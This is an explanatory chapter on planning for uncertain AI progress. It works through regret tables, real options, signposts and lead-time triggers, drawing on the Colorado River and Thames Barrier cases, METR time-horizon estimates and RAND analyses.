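Adoption need not follow a straight line either. Electric motors took nearly two decades to reach 5 percent of factory power, then gained another 45 percentage points in about the same time. The call center figures are consistent with a similar start. Call center employment is now 5.3 percent below its peak. If it keeps falling at its average pace since the peak, it will be about 11 percent below the peak in late 2029. If the total loss doubles every year instead, employment will be 42 percent below. A government that plans its retraining budget around only one of these paths could misjudge the job losses by a factor of four within three years.

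## Comparing plans across several futures

A planner who doesn't know which path AI will take can still work out how each plan would do on each path. If one plan does acceptably on every path, people who disagree about the forecast can agree on what to do. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments cannot depend on a single forecast of AI progress, even one that runs only to 2030.

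### Deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers thousands of houses knows roughly how many will burn down each year, but nobody has comparable data on AI in 2050. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three apply to AI. Forecasters disagree about whether AI's help with research will keep speeding up progress. They also disagree about timing, since Hassabis expects AGI within about three years, while the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 2050. And institutions may value outcomes differently, as when a finance ministry worries more about wasted spending than a hospital does.

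In ordinary decision analysis, a planner gives each future a probability and picks the plan with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues see two problems with this method under deep uncertainty. A group may never agree on the probabilities, and even if it does, the chosen plan may fail badly when those probabilities are wrong.

They therefore test the plans first and discuss probabilities at the end, when only a few still affect the choice. Similarly, military planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

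### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues, who worked at the research organization RAND, call their method robust decision making. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best plan in any of them. They measure this by regret, the extra loss from a plan compared with the best available plan for the future that occurs. The method has five steps:

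1. List the options, the uncertain quantities and the measures of success, including measures favored by people who disagree with each other.
2. Use a computer model to simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Search for futures in which an option does badly, and find out what they have in common.
4. Revise the option to cope with those futures, and test it again.
5. Compare the trade-offs between the best remaining options, and work out how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice.

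The 2003 study applied these steps to economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. It first compared 16 fixed policies for reducing pollution per dollar of output. A modest policy had little regret when judged by human development in rich countries. But it failed by a measure that covered the whole world and its environment in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per dollar fell. A crash effort worked in many of those futures but was an overreaction where pollution would have fallen anyway. Each of the 16 policies failed badly by at least one measure over a wide range of futures.

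Next, Lempert and colleagues tried pollution targets, with governments adjusting their policies each year to meet them. The targets did better until a computer search found a future in which reducing pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. Sticking to the target in that future wrecked those countries' economies. The next version allowed governments to relax a target that became too expensive.

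Lempert and colleagues introduced probabilities only at this stage. The revised plan had high regret in 51 of 2,278 sampled futures. In those 51, a plan that enforced its targets at any cost did better on average. The researchers calculated that a planner should switch to that plan only if each of the 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined probability of almost a fifth. Nobody can measure that probability, but officials can discuss whether it is above or below a fifth far more easily than they can agree on odds for every uncertain quantity.

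The study demonstrates a method and makes no recommendations on environmental policy. It used a simple existing model that left out education, among other things, and RAND experts stood in for the people the policies would affect.

### Sharing the Colorado River

Water managers have since used the method for real decisions. The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States, and its future flow depends on how the climate changes. In 2010 the seven states that share the river and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which manages its large dams, began studying whether the river could meet the states' needs until 2060.

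Researchers combined many possible sequences of Colorado River flow with six projections of water demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. They used a computer model to simulate the river month by month in each one. One test of success was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stayed above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

Under existing management, the downstream states were vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The historical record already included such conditions.

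The planners then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In each simulation, managers added the next measure in the package when reservoirs or river flow fell too low. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that emphasized the environment more cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well.

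Later simulations compared adding measures gradually with two fixed plans: keeping existing management, which had high regret in dry futures, and building everything, which had high regret in wet ones. Adding measures gradually was more balanced, but it still sometimes led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. The states went ahead with low-regret measures. No package in the study worked in every future, and in the driest ones the region would need more drastic changes, such as new ways of pricing water.

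The Bureau used the same approach to compare rules for operating the reservoirs after 2026. Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that because future flow is deeply uncertain, the analysis looks at how wide a range of conditions each set of rules can meet its goals in, and which flows make it fail. Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach (Methods)* (2026) describes one set of rules under which Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet in a ten-year drought that averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. A repeat of that decade would therefore probably take the lake below 3,500 feet under those rules, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any climate projection.

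The analysis could not remove the hard choice about who gives up water. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations*, even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilize the reservoirs in the driest futures. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced guidelines for only two years, within a ten-year framework for making later ones. The short term keeps other choices open, but it also postpones the argument about who takes those cuts.

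### Eight AI futures to 2050

A planner can build a first set of AI futures from three questions. Does growth in computing power slow early? Does AI progress speed up further AI research? How quickly do people and organizations adopt AI? Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among experts to similar questions.

The table gives dates for a demanding capability that requires 10^37 FLOP of effective compute, the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor. As in the earlier illustrative case, supply starts at 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and grows tenfold a year until spending reaches its ceiling, then 2.5-fold a year. Spending reaches its ceiling in 2028 if compute slows early and in 2034 if it slows late. Feedback doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which raises the two growth rates to about 28-fold and 4.5-fold a year. Wide use follows five years later if adoption is fast and 20 years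 later if it is slow.

| Progress | Compute slows | Feedback | Capability arrives | Wide use, fast adoption | Wide use, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2028 | No | 2048 | 2053 | 2068 |
| Steady | 2028 | Yes | 2039 | 2044 | 2059 |
| Steady | 2034 | No | 2039 | 2044 | 2059 |
| Fast | 2034 | Yes | 2033 | 2038 | 2053 |

The questions that matter depend on the plan. The speed of adoption is crucial for a retraining program, because if adoption is slow, wide use comes after 2050 in every row. It matters much less for defense against cyberattacks, since an attacker can use a new capability as soon as it exists. The two steady rows have the same dates, but a planner should treat them separately because their early signs would differ. Chip spending levels off while algorithms speed up in one, and the old trends continue in the other.

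Eight futures are enough to compare plans by hand but not enough to show that a plan is robust. In the 2003 study, the modest pollution policy did well in all three storylines that an environmental group had proposed, but it failed catastrophically in a slightly different version of one of them. For a large decision, a planner should start with these eight futures and have a computer vary the growth rates, dates and adoption times, using values both between and beyond those in the eight.

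### Three plans and their regrets

Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals and utilities from cyberattacks by AI. A fixed plan funds the same modest upgrades every year. A crash program builds the strongest defenses now. A staged plan builds some defenses now, and also trains staff and signs contracts so the government can expand those defenses later. The losses below are invented figures, in billions of dollars, for each plan's cost plus the damage from attacks. Regret is in brackets.

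| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 1 (0) | 8 (3) | 30 (25) | 25 |
| Crash program | 12 (11) | 6 (1) | 5 (0) | 11 |
| Staged plan | 3 (2) | 5 (0) | 10 (5) | 5 |

A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss in the same column. If progress is fast, the smallest loss is 5, so the fixed plan has a regret of 30 − 5, or 25.

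The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Here it favors the staged plan, which in any future loses at most $5 billion more than the best plan. The staged plan has the lowest loss only if progress is steady, and even then it beats the crash program by just $1 billion. The rule favors it because each of the other plans does very badly in at least one future.

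This rule suits a government that has to keep hospitals running whatever happens, but not everyone should use it. Lempert and colleagues note that an entrepreneur willing to risk a great deal for a fortune may care most about the few futures with huge gains.

### When the crash program is better

With probabilities, the planner can compare average losses instead. Let s, m and f be the chances of slow, steady and fast progress. The crash program has a lower expected loss than the staged plan if

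12s + 6m + 5f < 3s + 5m + 10f

Since the three chances add up to 1, this simplifies to

f > (1 + 8s) / 6

| Chance of slow progress | Crash program is better if the chance of fast progress exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 57% |

If slow progress is more than about 36 percent likely, the crash program can't have the lower expected loss, because too little probability is left for fast progress.

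Now suppose three advisers disagree:

| Adviser | Slow, steady, fast | Fixed plan | Crash program | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 40%, 10% | 6.7 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| B | 20%, 40%, 40% | 15.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| C | 10%, 30%, 60% | 20.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

*Expected loss in billions of dollars.*

Advisers A and B should both choose the staged plan, even though B thinks fast progress is four times as likely as A does, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. C should choose the crash program, and someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's recent dates would probably side with C, so the disagreement worth discussing is between B and C. B's choice is close, because B's estimate for fast progress is only three points below the threshold for choosing the crash program, and the two plans differ by just $0.2 billion at B's odds.

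### Paying to keep a choice open

A staged plan gets much of its value from letting the planner decide later. Economists call the ability to wait and then choose a real option, after the financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price in the future. The owner pays for that right today and uses it only if the share price rises enough. The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* covers five main approaches, including robust decision making and a version of real options for engineering projects.

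Suppose a power company is deciding whether to build a $600 million plant for AI data centers. The plant would earn $1,000 million over its life if demand is strong, but only $200 million if demand is weak. The company will know which in two years. Waiting until then to build would reduce earnings under strong demand to $700 million. If the company spends $50 million now on land and permits, it can build faster after the two years and earn $900 million if demand is strong.

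| Choice today | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +400 | −400 | 0 |
| Buy land and permits, then decide | +250 | −50 | +100 |
| Wait, then decide | +100 | 0 | +50 |

*Profit in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.*

If the chance of strong demand is 50 percent, buying the land and permits is the best choice, and it would remain so at any price up to $100 million. It is the best choice whenever the chance of strong demand is between 25 and 70 percent. Below that range the company should wait, and above it the company should build now.

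More uncertainty makes the option more valuable. Suppose the company would earn $200 million more in every row if demand is strong and $200 million less if it is weak. Building now would still break even on average, but the option would be worth $200 million instead of $100 million. With the option, the company gets the extra $200 million if demand is strong and avoids the larger loss by not building if demand is weak.

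An option has value only if the company learns something before it has to decide. If strong and weak demand still looked equally likely after two years, building would lose money on average, and the company would have spent the $50 million for nothing.

Governments can also prepare for AI in ways that keep their options open. Sarma and colleagues recommend that they build technical expertise, the capacity to test AI systems and ways to track AI progress, because these would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. They would have governments prepare retraining programs and unemployment insurance in advance, but wait for observed job losses before providing most help to displaced workers. On national security, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on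 avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping as many long-term options as possible.

### Objections and replies

The choice of futures can determine which plan looks best. The AI dates above, for example, assume no limit on algorithmic progress. With the earlier cap of five powers of ten on further algorithmic gains, feedback would hardly matter. The capability would arrive in about 2038 or 2039 if compute slowed late and in about 2055 if it slowed early, so the comparison would no longer include the fast future.

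Water planning has the same problem. Analysts often sample uncertain quantities evenly and treat them as independent. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* warns that these assumptions could change which policies look most robust, and compares four ways of choosing future conditions for the Colorado River.

Lempert and colleagues reply that planners should include doubtful futures. If an implausible future affects the choice, people can examine it and reject it, but they can't examine one that nobody included. This is a good answer to the charge that the set is too narrow, but it doesn't justify treating the futures as equally likely. A plan that succeeds in 90 percent of simulations does not have a 90 percent chance of success. The conditions that make a plan fail, such as a drought below 11.9 million acre-feet a year, depend much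 less on how the analyst chose the sample than the success rate does.

Another objection is that minimax regret ignores probability, so fast progress counts as much in the regret table if its chance is 1 percent as if it is 50 percent. Savage knew that his rule could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. The rule's results can also depend on plans that nobody wants. Adding a fourth plan that loses nothing if progress is fast and $50 billion otherwise would double the staged plan's largest regret to 10, almost as much as the crash program's 11, although neither plan has changed. Regret is therefore better for finding plans worth considering than for making the final choice, which is why the probability thresholds matter.

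Hedging also costs money, because the staged plan loses $2 billion more than the fixed plan if progress is slow. Someone who rules out fast progress and gives slow progress more than a 60 percent chance should prefer the fixed plan. But if fast progress has at least a 9 percent chance, the fixed plan cannot have the lower expected loss, however the rest of the probability is divided.

These calculations depend on the losses in the table, some of which are hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from being unprepared is vivid, while the harm from excessive caution is spread out and easy to overlook. Rules written too early can burden small companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. A planner who points only to possible catastrophes can justify almost any spending. If this overlooked harm added $5 billion to the crash program's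 loss in every future, the program could at best equal the staged plan.

The staged plan's estimated losses may also be too low. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations would not be ready in time if AI developed as fast as some laboratory leaders expect. If delays in expanding the defenses raised the staged plan's loss under fast progress from $10 billion to more than $16 billion, its largest regret would exceed the crash program's.

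## Setting warning signs and triggers

The staged plan for protecting hospitals and utilities had the smallest regret because the government could expand its defenses later. To do that in time, officials have to know what to watch and when to act. A signpost is a quantity that planners watch to see whether the plan's assumptions still hold. A trigger is a value of a signpost at which a prepared action starts. The lead time is the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect. The longer the lead time, the further ahead of the danger the trigger has to be.

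### The assumptions a plan rests on

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending trends. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan.
2. Find the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
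3. Choose signposts that would clearly show each of these assumptions weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption hold (or help it fail, if that would be welcome).
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on the same method, Dewar explains the last two steps using the example of a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to the repair shop beforehand is a shaping action, while asking to borrow a neighbor's car if your own breaks down is a hedging action.

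Assumptions that nobody has written down are the hardest to find. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, but agreed to consider the possibility of a downturn. The market turned down before the company had finished doing so.

Planners also tend to discard failures that seem unlikely. The Army had long assumed it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues note that nobody would have picked the end of the Soviet threat as the most plausible way for that assumption to fail. They advise planners to list possible events before judging how likely they are.

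For the staged plan against cyberattacks, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot yet carry out a month-long attack alone | Longest attack that the best models complete in independent tests | Press developers for stronger safeguards | Keep offline backups in every hospital |
| Contractors can expand the defenses in 18 months | Staff vacancies and delivery times | Train staff and sign contracts now | Stockpile the equipment that takes longest to arrive |
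| Developers let the government test models before release | Number of models released without a test | Make testing a condition of government contracts | Assume that untested models are a generation ahead |

Royal Dutch Shell used signposts when considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment depended on gas prices staying high. An informal European agreement limited the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the market, and Shell's planners saw that better relations with Moscow could end the limit and let in cheap gas. Their signposts were reformers who might come to power, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As a hedge, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves for half their price six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues take this account from Peter Schwartz,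 who had led Shell's scenario planning, and participants' success stories seldom mention the signposts that came to nothing.

A planner doesn't have the resources to carry out every shaping and hedging action at once. To decide which ones to start now, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could see the failure coming, and how long the action would take to work. The planner can wait for a warning if it would come early enough for the action to take effect, and can also wait if the action would still help after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, the action is a candidate for starting immediately.

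### Pathways and sell-by dates

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) build on this method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* by planning a sequence of actions. They assume that any action may eventually stop meeting the plan's objectives. The conditions under which this happens are the action's tipping point, and the time when those conditions arrive is its sell-by date. A flood wall's tipping point might be half a meter of sea level rise in every scenario, but its sell-by date would depend on how fast the sea rises.

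The planners then draw something like a metro map, in which each line is an action and each station is a chance to change to another. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action B would last only about five more years, so anyone who chose it would soon have to switch again. Actions A and D would last the full century in every scenario, while Action C would do so in most but fail early in one. A scorecard lists the costs and side effects of each of the nine routes through the map.

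The sell-by dates only need to be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it enough to know that a tipping point will come in about 50 years, within a range of 40 to 60. They tried the method on the real problem of managing water in the Rhine delta, but only on paper. They also quote a warning from Dewar and colleagues that nobody can prove a planning method works by watching one plan without a competing plan running alongside it. The case for these methods therefore rests mostly on their logic and on examples of their use.

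### How the Thames plan changed

London has the longest-running example. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan to protect the Thames estuary to 2100 and beyond. The agency's 2021 monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100*, reports that the plan covers 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. Walls and embankments line the river, and the Thames Barrier in east London closes against storm tides.

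The barrier also closes when a high tide would spill over the walls upstream. If the sea rises and the walls stay the same height, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. The agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. That limit is the tipping point for the upstream walls. Engineers can track how close it is by counting closures, and the agency uses sea level projections to estimate when it will be reached.

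The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defenses, barrier closures and public attitudes to flood risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. By 2021 it had found that the sea near the mouth of the estuary rose 1.4 millimeters a year on average between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 millimeters a year after 1990. Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision:

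| Step | Date in 2012 | Date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency wanted more time for planning and approval, so it raised the barrier's lead time from 20 years to 30. This moved the decision ten years earlier, even though the date for having the barrier ready stayed the same. The agency also found that planning the downstream work would take 10 to 15 years instead of five. A planner who monitored only the sea would have missed both changes. The longer lead time for the barrier was expected, because the project had been using an estimate of 20 to 30 years for major changes, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024).

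Even a 30-year lead time may be too short. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) ("New Thames Barrier Needed 20 Years Earlier, Media Report") relays a Financial Times report that climate change has brought forward the need for a new barrier by two decades. If the barrier is now needed in 2050 instead of 2070, a 30-year lead time would have required a decision in 2020, and a 20-year lead time requires one by 2030.

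### The lead-time rule

For the Thames, a planner can allow for the lead time by subtraction. At 3.6 millimeters a year, the sea rises about 11 centimeters in 30 years, so the trigger has to be 11 centimeters below the level of concern. For a quantity that keeps doubling, the planner has to divide:

trigger = level of concern / 2^(L/D)

L is the lead time and D is the doubling time, both in months. The quantity doubles L/D times during the lead time, so a response that starts at the trigger takes effect just as the quantity reaches the level of concern.

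Suppose the government wants its defenses ready before AI has a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, and expanding them takes 18 months. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow by a factor of about 6 during the expansion, so the trigger for starting is a time horizon of 28 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 32, and the trigger is about 5 hours.

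| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92 hours | 53 hours |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 17 hours |
| 18 months | 28 hours | 5 hours |
| 39 months, as for the EU AI Act | 3.5 hours | 5.5 minutes |

*Level of concern: 167 hours.*

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, so a mistake about the growth rate matters more for AI than for the Thames. If acting late would be much worse than acting early, the planner should use the faster rate.

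The last row shows why a trigger is of little use for starting work on a new law. GPT-4's time horizon in 2023 was about three and a half minutes, and no parliament would have started drafting a law on month-long AI tasks when models reached five minutes. Lawmakers can instead pass a law early that gives officials powers to use later. The trigger then only has to allow for the time officials need to use those powers, which might be six months instead of 39.

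The lead time also has to include any delay in noticing that a trigger has been reached. If testers need up to six months to measure a new model and officials wait for the result before responding, the lead time grows from 18 months to 24, and the triggers fall to 15.5 hours and 1.6 hours. A planner who wants to allow for a factor-of-two error in the measurement should also halve both triggers.

By this rule, the government in the example is already late. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026 was 320 minutes, slightly above the 5-hour trigger, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February was 12 hours. Starting from 12 hours, horizons would reach 167 hours in March 2027 if they double every 3.6 months, and in April 2028 if they double every seven months. An 18-month expansion that began in December 2026 would finish in June 2028, after both dates. Uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate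 could shift those dates considerably, but officials should plan as though the trigger has passed. They could protect the most exposed hospitals first, or find parts of the work they can finish within a year.

### RAND's advice on triggers for AI

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, but advise putting little weight on specific arrival dates, which they rate as weak ones. They also recommend conditional forecasts. An official can't judge from a single estimate of 20 percent whether a policy would change an event's probability, so two estimates, one with the policy and one without, would be more useful.

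They warn that if governments have not prepared, developers may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. They also warn that hasty regulation burdens small companies and can restrict open-source development and hamper the use of AI for defense.

Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest different triggers for different policies:

| Policy | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | A capability that tests demonstrate, before the model's release |
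| Research, infrastructure and skills | No trigger; governments should fund these continuously |
| Help for displaced workers | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity, with the programs built in advance |

For security, they advise assuming the earlier of the plausible dates, because a government loses much more by being unprepared for a dangerous capability than by building test facilities too soon.

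Two proposed triggers are AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. These triggers are useful for rethinking a plan, but they come too late to start a response that takes a long time. To be ready for two-week projects (80 working hours) with an 18-month lead time, a government would have to start at a horizon of about 13 hours, or 2.5 hours at the faster doubling rate. The research trigger also needs to specify how to measure the share of research that is automated. A company whose agents write nearly all its code but choose few of its experiments could report a share well above half if it counted lines of code, or well below half if it counted decisions.

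Sarma and colleagues also warn against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When a milestone is reached, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

That is a good reason to leave large decisions, such as blocking the release of a model, to the officials of the day. But if a trigger only starts a discussion, that adds to the lead time. A workable compromise is for the trigger to start cheap, reversible steps automatically, such as hiring testers or activating a contract, and to set a deadline for the large decisions.

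### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

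Acting when a forecast shows a measure reaching the level of concern within the lead time is equivalent to the lead-time rule of acting when the measure reaches a sixth of that level. The forecast version also adjusts automatically if growth speeds up. Because the policy accepts either a measurement or a forecast as evidence, the threshold applies as soon as either one meets it. This makes false alarms more likely and late ones less likely, which is sensible if the safeguards take a long time to build.

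Waiting for observed progress could have meant a long argument, because METR's estimates of the speed-up, published five days earlier, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmark data. Reasonable people could have disagreed about whether the company had crossed almost any threshold in that range.

Outsiders cannot check a company's expectations, which is a weakness in any threshold that depends on them. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of its threshold could forecast slower progress, and nobody could prove it wrong for some time. Anthropic did the opposite, but in a document for investors, who may see fast progress as good news as well as a risk. If companies published the forecasts behind such decisions, with numbers and dates, others could score them later and learn how far to trust the next ones.

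In Haasnoot and colleagues' terms, a threshold is a trigger only if someone has specified in advance what will happen when it is reached. Governments can use Anthropic's announcement as a signpost in their own plans, but they have to decide how they will respond to it. A health ministry, for example, could decide to review hospital defenses immediately whenever a leading developer makes an announcement of this kind.

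### Saturated measures and withheld data

A warning sign is useless if the measure it relies on levels off before reaching the trigger. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023. Many leading models since then have clustered in the high 80s, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the test is hardly useful for comparing them. A government that set its trigger at 95 percent might have waited for years while AI improved in ways the test didn't measure.

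The 28-hour trigger has the same problem on METR's version 1.1 tasks, which give unreliable results above 16 hours. A 16-hour trigger would still work, and would leave about 24 months before horizons reach a 167-hour level of concern if they double every seven months, or 12 months if they double every 3.6 months. Planners should also decide in advance what to do if no replacement test is ready by then. The safer choice is to treat a model at the top of the scale as having passed the trigger.

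Data can also disappear because companies withhold them. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and only the developers can measure it well. Competition and fear of regulation give each company reasons not to share its measurements. Anthropic, for example, redacted material from METR's assessment. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies agree on a standard way to record AI's contribution, perhaps through voluntary commitments or with the government's help. They expect outsiders' guesses from indirect signs to be far less reliable.

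Published results can mislead too. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it on a public leaderboard, but the model it released was substantially different. Dewar and colleagues recommend signposts that are hard to misrepresent. Chip purchases and data center construction are harder to misrepresent than test scores, but they reveal much less about what a model can do, so a planner will probably need both kinds of signpost.

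### False alarms

PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013/14. In a typical year since the mid-2000s, it had closed six or seven times. If the limit of 50 had applied to single years, one bad winter would have taken the barrier to its tipping point. Because the limit is an average, the agency could wait to see whether the closures continued.

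AI planners have less time to average out measurement errors. Suppose each new model's true time horizon is half the trigger, and one standard deviation of measurement error is a factor of two. Each model then has a 16 percent chance of measuring above the trigger. If testers measure five such models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58 percent. Requiring two independent tests to exceed the trigger would cut the chance for each model from 16 to 2.5 percent. The second test should come from another organization and use different tasks, so that its errors are independent of the first test's.

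If the second test takes three months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 while the planner waits for confirmation. To compensate, the planner has to set the first trigger lower by the same factor, which brings back some of the false alarms.

How many false alarms to accept depends on their cost. An action is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the danger is real. Suppose a successful attack would cause $20 billion of damage that the defenses could prevent. Spending $1 billion on preparations is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5 percent, while an $8 billion expansion requires a chance above 40 percent. So the plan should set a low trigger for the preparations, which will sometimes prove unnecessary, and a higher one for the full expansion.

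### Triggers that move once reached

Once a signpost reaches its trigger, acting costs money, so everyone involved has a motive to decide that the trigger was wrong, and sometimes it was. PreventionWeb reports that the Environment Agency expects the Thames Barrier to last until 2070, four decades longer than its designers planned, because of better maintenance and new predictions about sea levels. The agency has a useful rule of keeping the required height of the defenses in each phase and changing only the dates when such predictions change.

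The lead-time rule gives AI planners less protection against motivated changes, because the trigger depends on the doubling time. Someone who wants to delay can argue that progress has slowed. If the other planners accept a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6, the trigger for an 18-month response rises from 5 hours to 28, and a model that had passed the old trigger is well below the new one. The new figure might be right, but the plan should specify in advance which data and period determine the doubling time.

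The plan should also list the acceptable reasons for moving a trigger, such as a better test or a shorter lead time. The cost of acting should not be on that list, since the planners took it into account when they set the trigger. Someone outside the organization that would have to pay should decide whether to move a trigger.

### Gains that arrive without warning

Triggers work only if the signpost changes gradually enough to give warning. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon 2.2 times that of Opus 4.5, so a planner could allow for another jump of that size by dividing the trigger value by 2.2. A lower trigger doesn't help if a capability goes from absent to dangerous in a single release, or if a developer keeps a model private until it is well past the trigger.

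Army planners usually expected several years between the first demonstration of a new weapons technology and its use in the field, which gave them time to respond. But the effectiveness of anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War came as a surprise. Dewar and colleagues conclude that where such a surprise is possible, some hedging has to start immediately.

For hospitals, the measures to start early are those that work against many kinds of attack and take a long time to put in place, such as offline copies of patient records, spare equipment, and drills in which staff work without the network. Some of the money spent on them will be wasted if AI progresses slowly. But if a hospital needs two years to learn to run without its network, and the next model release could give attackers the means to shut that network down, the hospital has to start before any warning sign appears.
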